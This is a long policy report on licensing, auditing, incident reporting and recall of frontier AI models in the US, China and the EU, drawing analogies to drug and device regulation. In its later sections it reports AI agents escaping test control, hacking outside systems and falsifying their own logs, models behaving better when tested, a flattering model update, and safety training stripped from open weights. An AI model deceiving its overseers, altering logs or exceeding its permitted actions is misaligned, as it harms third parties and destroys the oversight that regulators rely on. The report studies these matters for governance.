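On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed a two-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it too, and have independent board members oversee all of this.

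The accord covers more than the June order because it includes biological and chemical threats and applies during training as well as before release. But it has no legal force; Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its job is to put the accord into practice. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. In November the White House said Trump had formally established the Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks. The Associated Press found that the administration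 had still not said how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises.

### Is an informal system worse than a licence?

The Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI, but it argues that the system of summer 2026 was worse than a formal one. A licensing law would define officials' powers, require them to publish their reasons, and let companies respond and appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, under standards that were not public, and the public learned of the alleged jailbreak from the press. Cato concludes that the White House can punish any AI company it dislikes if it can find a suitable legal tool.

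This worry has a basis in Anthropic's history with the administration. Earlier in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to remove safeguards that stopped the military from using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court later ruled that the government must remove the designation, but a related case was still pending.

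That does not prove the Fable order was retaliation. Mythos was unusually good at hacking, so any government would have paid it particular attention. OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, also had to delay a model. Outsiders cannot tell whether the order was motivated by safety or politics, because the letter, the evidence and the conditions for lifting the controls were all secret.

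By Cato's own account, Anthropic had cooperated with the voluntary tests and been told that the model was safe. The episode therefore does not show, as Cato claims, that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. It suggests that passing the tests does not protect developers, which is more worrying for them.

An informal system has some advantages. Anthropic had its models back in 18 days, whereas the FDA withdrew Makena two and a half years after first proposing to. A law would not keep politics out either, as the FDA's dispute with Sarepta over Elevidys suggests. But outsiders could follow that dispute, and Sarepta could have challenged a formal withdrawal. Cato is probably right that a statute makes abuse easier to detect and contest, even if it cannot prevent it.

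Anthropic similarly said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Several bills now before Congress would create such a process.

### China: permission, mainly for content

China has required approval in practice since August 2023, when its interim rules on generative AI took effect. Before offering the public a service capable of influencing opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Provincial officials review the file and test the model with their own questions before the national office decides. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. A product built on an accepted model needs only a simpler registration with the local office, much as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed for low-risk uses of an approved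 model.

The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The company or an outside assessor draws questions at random from three banks.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might produce harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
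| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third bank is a sensible addition because the standard then limits needless refusals as well as failures to refuse. Without it, a model could pass by refusing everything, just as a drug regulator could avoid approving bad drugs by approving nothing.

The test is also good at separating models near the pass mark. A model that gives unacceptable answers to 8% of the questions in the first bank would pass about 99% of the time, while one that does so for 12% would pass about 3% of the time. Assessors must also check by hand at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

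The test's content is much less useful for frontier safety. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or damage to the country's image. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine. An earlier version urged companies to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps make biological weapons, but set no test for any of these.

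A 90% pass mark would allow 100 bad answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable if the answers are offensive remarks, but the mark would be far too low if each one gave a stranger working instructions for a weapon.

The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company can train a model and use it internally without filing, and it is doubtful whether the rules cover a company that only posts a model's weights online. This gap is large because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

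China's system therefore has both powers that Carpenter and Ezell consider essential to approval regulation, but it uses them largely to control political speech. This is the clearest example of the misuse that Cato fears. It also shows that what a regulator tests for can matter more than how much power it has.

### The European Union: duties without permission

Levi and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act sets binding obligations for general-purpose models, with significant penalties. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data.

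The act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. It must reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

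The act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It names four risks that every developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The developer sets its own limits for acceptable risk, explains them, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

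Letting developers set their own limits avoids a fixed standard that quickly goes out of date. It also means two companies could judge the same test result differently. The AI Office can challenge a weak limit, but it needs enough expertise to recognise one.

Under the act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model directly or through outside experts, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on sale in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

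The Commission can require tests and take a model off the market, but the power to remove a model usually matters only after people have started using it. This approach resembles American food regulation, and it works badly for open-weight models because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### The three systems compared

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
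| Legal force | Voluntary testing, but export controls can bind | Binding before public launch | Binding duties, but no permission needed |
| Published criteria | None for which models count or what is safe enough | Sizes of the question banks and pass marks | Duties and main risks; developers set the limits |
| Published results | None from CAISI since June | A list of accepted services, without scores | Reports go to the AI Office; the code asks for public summaries in some cases |
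| Appeal | None under the June order | Possible in principle, but hard for outsiders to observe | EU courts |

An American developer has the least information about what the government expects. The June order states that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a company could not sue if a 30-day review took 60 days. The company could end its voluntary cooperation, but after the Fable episode it has reason to wonder what would happen if it did.

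The EU has the strongest legal process and China has the most precise criteria. The United States has gone furthest in testing models' hacking ability before release, at least among governments that regulate frontier developers directly. The British government tests the same models through its AI Security Institute (AISI) and publishes more of its findings. Both the US and British governments test by agreement with developers.

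When the FDA approves a new drug, it publishes its reviewers' analysis, including their doubts. No government publishes a comparable review of a frontier model. Most of what the public knows about tests of these models comes from AISI and from the developers' own documents, and developers can choose whether to include AISI's findings in those documents.

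## Who should do the testing: the state, private auditors or the developer?

Developers will probably always run most of the tests on their own models, because they know the models best and can test them every day. Drug companies also run their own trials, and patients are protected because someone else checks the results. For AI, the main choice is who should check the developers' results, who should pick the checkers and who should pay them.

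### When the maker runs the tests

A drug company designs its own pivotal trials, hires the hospitals and pays for it all. This spares taxpayers the cost and discourages the company from testing weak drugs. But a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug wants a good result. The FDA therefore comments on the trial plan beforehand, reruns the analysis and inspects some hospitals.

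FDA inspections can catch fraud. In a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, an Alabama doctor who was paid $400 for each patient enrolled more than 400 people and made up much of the data. A contractor's employee had noticed warning signs, but the drug's maker submitted the study anyway. FDA inspectors uncovered the fraud, and the doctor went to prison.

Some rules rely much more on the maker. American food companies, for example, judge the safety of their own new ingredients, and car makers test their own cars' emissions, with the government repeating only some of the tests. Volkswagen exploited this by installing software that recognised the standard laboratory test and fully switched on the pollution controls only during it, so repeating the test would have given the same false result. University researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road, and in 2015 the company admitted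 that about 11 million cars had the software.

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests on purpose, whereas an AI model may behave better in tests without its developer intending it. In both cases, an outside checker who just repeats the maker's tests will learn little. The checker needs different tests, chosen without the developer's help, and records of what the model does in real use.

### When the maker pays the regulator

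Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for deadlines. An application for a new drug now costs more than $4 million, and fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. The agency aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, or six months for priority drugs. Congress renews the scheme every five years, after the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry.

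A company owes the FDA's review fee whatever the agency decides, so the review deadline may do more harm than the fee. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new boxed warning.

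Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff found errors in the data, but the researchers corrected them and said the pattern remained. Downing's later study also found more safety problems with drugs approved near deadlines. This makes it less likely that the pattern is due to chance, although rushed reviews may not be the cause.

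An AI regulator would need deadlines, because a model could be obsolete before a slow review ended. But if the testers still have doubts at the deadline, the law should let them extend the review for a stated reason without the agency losing money. A yearly charge based on a developer's size would also be safer than a fee for each model, because the agency's income would not depend on attracting applications.

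### When the maker pays a private inspector

In the European Union, private companies do much of the checking of medical devices. The maker of a riskier device chooses and pays a *notified body* to examine the device and the factory. Notified bodies are organisations that member states have authorised to check whether devices meet EU requirements. If the device passes, the maker can sell it throughout the EU. This lets regulators use experts they don't have to employ, but the notified body's customer is the company it is judging.

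The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. From about 2001 it filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence. TÜV never had the implants tested and never examined PIP's business records, which would have shown what PIP was buying.

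French government inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusually high number of ruptures. As many as 400,000 women had received PIP implants. PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the law had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. French appeal courts nevertheless held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

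The fraud deceived TÜV too, but an inspection that works only if the company is honest gives the public little protection. A 2012 investigation by the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* suggested the weakness went beyond one notified body. Reporters invented a hip implant with a design much like one that had already failed in patients, and found a notified body willing to approve it.

The EU responded with a stricter law in 2017. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. Lead auditors must rotate, and experts from the European Commission and other member states help vet each notified body. A company may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same device, and it must disclose earlier refusals.

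The last rule matters because a company could otherwise keep trying auditors until one passes its product. Suppose a product has a serious flaw that each of five auditors has an 80% chance of finding. If the regulator assigns one auditor, the product has a 20% chance of passing. If the company can try all five and show only the best result, that chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), even if every auditor is honest.

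The reform did not change who chooses and pays the auditor. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests that this was a mistake. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the main air pollution limit, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

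The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule alone. A chimney is also easier to recheck than a frontier model. Even so, the experiment is much stronger evidence than a case study like PIP, and lawmakers could adopt all of its changes together for AI.

### Conformity assessment for AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act uses both self-certification and notified bodies. Makers of most high-risk systems on the act's list, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, check their own quality controls and technical documents against the act and then declare that the system complies. Systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features need a notified body, unless the maker has fully applied official European standards. If AI is part of a product that already needs an outside assessment,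 such as a riskier medical device, the same notified body also checks the AI.

Who does the assessing depends partly on which laws already existed. Hiring software seems a poor candidate for self-assessment, because an applicant rejected by a biased program may never find out that it was biased. Authorities can demand the developer's documents, but usually only after the system is in use. General-purpose models don't go through this procedure.

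### Three bills before Congress

In the United States, voluntary testing by CAISI is still the main outside check on frontier models. Three proposals in Congress would replace it with legal duties. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ most over who does the testing.

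| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Conditions for release | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | The developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards, though the government can block a dangerous model |
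| Closest existing system | Meat inspectors in a slaughterhouse | Drug approval, but with private testers | Audits of company accounts |

An *independent verification organisation* is a private body that the government licenses or recognises to check AI developers.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. That addresses Geoffrey Hinton's worry about AI that builds better AI. Rep. Sara Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" in the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

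Inspectors who work on site see what a company does on ordinary days, and the company cannot choose friendlier ones. But they may come to see things as the company does, or hope for a job there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant, normally moves them after seven years at most. AI evaluators would need a similar rule, probably with a shorter limit, because AI companies pay so well.

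Government evaluators can also come under political pressure. The White House's influence over CAISI and the secret decision to take Fable 5 off the market are good reasons to worry about this. Private testers with legal protection might be harder for a president to silence. So the choice depends partly on whether officials who want to please the White House are a bigger worry than auditors who want to please their clients.

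Supporters of private testing also argue that it can adapt faster than government. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes private testing. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published for the July version of the FRONTIER Act, he calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes. Competition could produce better tests, but if developers choose the verifier, it could also produce easier ones. Making verifiers answer for outcomes is meant to prevent this, but it would be hard to do for catastrophes, because even a careless verifier might go many years without one.

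The July version of the bill had bipartisan sponsors. It would require large developers to have an annual audit, and about five of the largest would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supported the bill but wanted some of its auditing provisions clarified.

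In November, Trahan released the revised version. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a federal floor, which leaves states free to go further. Its weakness is the lack of binding standards. An accountant can say whether a company's accounts are correct because every company has to follow the same accounting rules. Without such rules, an AI auditor may be able to say only that a developer has followed its own safety framework, however weak that is.

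Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen and truly independent people verify them. He is right, because an auditor who arrives once a year depends on what the company chose to write down, and that can be incomplete, as Cruise's account of its crash was.

The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to drug approval, since release depends on permission. It could work well if the private organisations supplied evidence and officials made the decision. If officials simply accepted the organisations' verdicts, it would be more like Europe's system for medical devices.

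None of the three will take effect soon. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then.

### Audits already on the calendar

Illinois has moved faster than Congress to require independent audits. A law its governor signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have one every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In November a report for California's governor proposed independent monitors inside AI companies.

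The first audits may come from the White House accord that six companies signed in September. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that on 3 December the administration announced dates for the accord's promises. By 31 December, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

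The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the companies must have standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat even with a law behind it. The audits could still be useful practice, especially if the companies published the auditors' instructions and findings.

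### What the developers ask for

OpenAI publicly supported licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. It has since taken a milder position, and in September 2026 one of its senior executives endorsed a plan for mandatory outside reviews of AI models, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Anthropic has written its own draft bill and shown it privately to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the leaked text. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers regularly. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any imminent danger of the kinds the bill lists. The developer could pay them, provided the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations'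 results".

Paying auditors the same fee for a good or bad report is necessary but far from enough, because they still want the client to come back next year. Assigning auditors at random or paying them from a common fund would deal with this, and neither would cost developers much more.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This reverses the burden of proof in drug law, so the model would go on sale if the evidence were inconclusive.

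*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the company's bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic defended its proposals as sensible but later said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company's interest in narrow government powers is understandable, because it lost its two best models for 18 days under a secret order. But a law could limit arbitrary decisions by requiring published reasons and allowing appeals, without making the government prove that a catastrophe is imminent.

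Many campaign groups want more than the developers do. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards that the government sets. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomes the idea of independent monitors inside companies but argues that the law must require every company to have them, because otherwise the developers that most need a monitor could decline one.

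### Are there enough testers?

All of these plans need people who can test a frontier model better than its developer expects. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for regulation, warns that a rule requiring tests before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. It adds that an industry of private assessors would have to start from scratch. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

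A rough calculation suggests that a government team of 100 could do the testing. Suppose five developers each produce ten models a year that need a full evaluation, and each evaluation takes six testers four weeks. That is 1,200 weeks of work a year, or about 26 people working full time. CAISI could not do this now, because its 30 or so staff have other duties. A team of 100 would also have time to investigate incidents and develop new tests, and it would still be much smaller than the FDA's drug review staff, which numbers in the thousands.

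Recruiting the right 100 people would be harder than funding their posts. The best candidates can earn far more at the companies they would be testing, and testers would also need computing power and deep access to the models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act created a senior position to run the system but provided no money for it.

The EU's stricter medical device rules, which followed the PIP scandal, required more testing than the testers could do. By October 2022, companies had applied for about 8,100 certificates under the rules, and notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000. The EU had to postpone its deadlines, for some devices until the end of 2028. Congress could avoid the same problem with AI by funding the testers first and phasing in the testing requirements, starting with the largest developers.

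### Would a licence violate free speech?

American courts are very suspicious of *prior restraint*, the requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. Language models produce text, and developers write code to build them, so a developer could argue that a licensing law is a prior restraint, an objection that does not arise for drugs.

There is some precedent for challenging government licensing of software as a restraint on speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled, by two judges to one, that his source code was speech and that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules first, so the question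 was never settled.

The main reply is that the government may regulate what software does, even if the code also expresses ideas. A different appeals court used this reasoning in 2001 to uphold a ban on distributing a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. This reasoning fits a model's parameters even better, because nobody can learn the developer's opinions by reading billions of numbers. Courts have also not decided that everything a chatbot writes is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to assume that it is in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a boy's death.

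This reply is convincing for tests of actions, such as whether an agent can break into a network, but less so for tests of whether a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus. The explanation is text, and the government would need to show a very serious danger. A test like China's, which marks a model down for criticising the state, would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Developers of open-weight models would probably have the best case, because publishing a model looks more like publishing a book than running a commercial service does.

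In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a state film board could require films to be submitted in advance only if it decided quickly, carried the burden of proof and went promptly to a judge if it wanted to ban one. If courts treated model licences the same way, the government would have to justify refusing one, and the law would lose the feature that makes drug approval so strict, which is that the applicant must prove its drug is safe and effective. Audits and on-site evaluators are legally safer because they do not by themselves stop a developer from publishing anything.

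Private testing raises a separate constitutional problem, because Congress may not give government power to a private body without supervision. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write the safety rules for horse racing, and Congress then gave the Federal Trade Commission the power to change those rules. The MONITOR Act could avoid this problem by leaving the final decision on each model to the Commerce Department.

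## How could harms be found and products withdrawn after an AI release?

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can record every use and can change the model or switch it off within hours, which no drug company can do with its pills. However, the developer also holds nearly all the evidence of harm, and so far the law requires it to report very little. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch how people use the model or withdraw it.

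### Who would notice?

Monitoring starts when someone notices a harm and suspects the product. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack on its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face is a technology company, but a small business might see only that its website had changed, and have no way to tell whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. Mission Local mentions a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of it only when Reuters reported it in September.

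A patient who has a side effect can name the drug they took. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems, which would help outsiders trace a system and report problems with it. Identifiers would help with ordinary agents that make mistakes, but an agent that had escaped from a test or was being used by a criminal would probably not show one.

### The duty to report

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

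- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack without human oversight.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out such deception don't count.

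Only the last of these covers a near miss. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same list because amendments signed in March aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's AI Act covers many more harms.

| Law | Start | What triggers a report | Deadline | What outsiders see |
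|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The four incidents above | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Nearly the same four | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger | An anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| EU, high-risk uses | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | No routine publication |
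| EU, models with systemic risk | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | No routine publication |

The dates for high-risk uses come from a delay that the European Parliament approved this year. The delay covers the sections that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The articles on monitoring and incident reports are in another chapter, which was due to start applying in August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect until the classification applies. If a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model, only the EU's AI Office will supervise that product and receive its incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

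The EU will also require makers of high-risk systems to look for problems. They will need a written plan and must collect data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never looks for incidents has none to report. New York's 72-hour period starts earlier, when the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

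SB 53 is also hard to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only developers with revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers must report too.

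### What have these laws produced?

The public has not seen any reports filed under SB 53. They are exempt from public records requests, and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027. New York's reports will also be exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

California's emergency services office, which receives the reports, told state legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception trigger could have applied. Mission Local notes that the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deceiving a developer to avoid monitoring, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. The state could reply that the incident did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but SB 53 does not explain how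 to judge that. Either way, the threshold is too high if agents can attack another company without triggering a report.

California's attorney general is suing OpenAI under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. In its complaint, the state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

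OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A bill introduced in December would lower the catastrophe threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to report loss-of-control incidents like the one at Hugging Face (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*).

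### Turning reports into rates

An SB 53 incident report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. It does not have to include the model's version, the tools it had, which safeguards were on, or how many tasks it had done. Without those details, officials cannot combine reports from different companies or work out how often something goes wrong. Reports of drug side effects also cannot be used to work out how often the effects occur.

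*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the triage of incident information as one of the choices California still has to make. States will also need to compare the information they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests doing this through a secure system that financial regulators already use.

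Voluntary databases have the same problem with rates. The AI Incident Database, started in 2020, collects mostly press reports of harm, and the OECD runs a similar monitor that gathers news stories automatically. They can show that a kind of failure has happened and how, which is useful to a hospital choosing software. But if entries doubled in a year while AI use tripled, the database would seem to show growing danger even though reported harms per use had fallen by a third. The databases also miss harms that journalists don't hear about, and would have missed the German website for months.

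AI companies know more, but they share that information mainly with one another. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The report found few details of how the companies use the agreement.

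Aviation has a better model for near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations. A similar system for AI could reveal many incidents that companies now have reasons not to disclose, though it should supplement mandatory reports of serious harm.

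### Searching the logs

Logs could make up for much of what people fail to report. An AI developer can count every task, whereas a drug regulator never knows exactly how many people took a pill on a given day. Rare harms are still hard to find in those logs. Suppose users set a billion tasks a day and 100 of them involve a serious attack. A program that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tasks would flag 90 attacks and about a million harmless tasks. Running the flagged tasks through a second, independent check of equal accuracy would leave about 81 attacks and 1,000 false alarms, few enough for a team of people to read.

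A log records what the model did, but often not what happened next. If someone follows a model's bad medical advice and falls ill, the harm appears in a hospital's records, not the developer's. Some business customers also have contracts that require the developer to delete their data immediately.

Keeping every chat would make investigations easier, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. In 2025, an American court hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. The company objected that this violated users' privacy. A safety rule that required permanent storage would cause the same conflict on a larger scale.

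An AI regulator could follow the model of the FDA's Sentinel System, in which insurers keep their own records and send the agency only totals. The regulator could send every developer the same query, such as how many agents per million tasks had entered an outside system without permission, and get comparable rates for each model without reading anyone's chats. To check that the totals were complete, it could secretly plant test cases and see whether developers counted them.

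To investigate a serious incident, the regulator would need the logs themselves. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided what outside investigators could examine. Mission Local reports that the investigators studied only an 18-day period, although the company had detected irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to assess how well it had responded. A drug company cannot set such limits on an FDA inspection. OpenAI's agents also altered logs, so developers should store them where agents cannot change them.

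### Ordering a change

Developers can correct a hosted model quickly. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users and agree with harmful ideas, even though the company's tests had looked good. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. By comparison, the painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale for more than four years after a trial first showed extra heart attacks.

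This speed is risky because a faulty correction also reaches everyone at once. Developers can reduce the risk by giving an update to a small share of users first. Switching a model off can hurt people who depend on it, as Anthropic's customers found in June, so a hospital or power company should have a fallback ready.

American states cannot yet order a company to withdraw an AI model. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties but gives nobody the power to withdraw one. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that companies have verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order a shutdown in an emergency. New York Governor Hochul has said her state could require a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov.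 Hochul announces*). The EU can already order a general-purpose model off the market.

### Why open-weight models cannot be recalled

A shutdown order works only on copies the developer controls. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. A developer also cannot make people who have the weights install a correction or keep the safeguards. Later in 2023, researchers undid the safety training of a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

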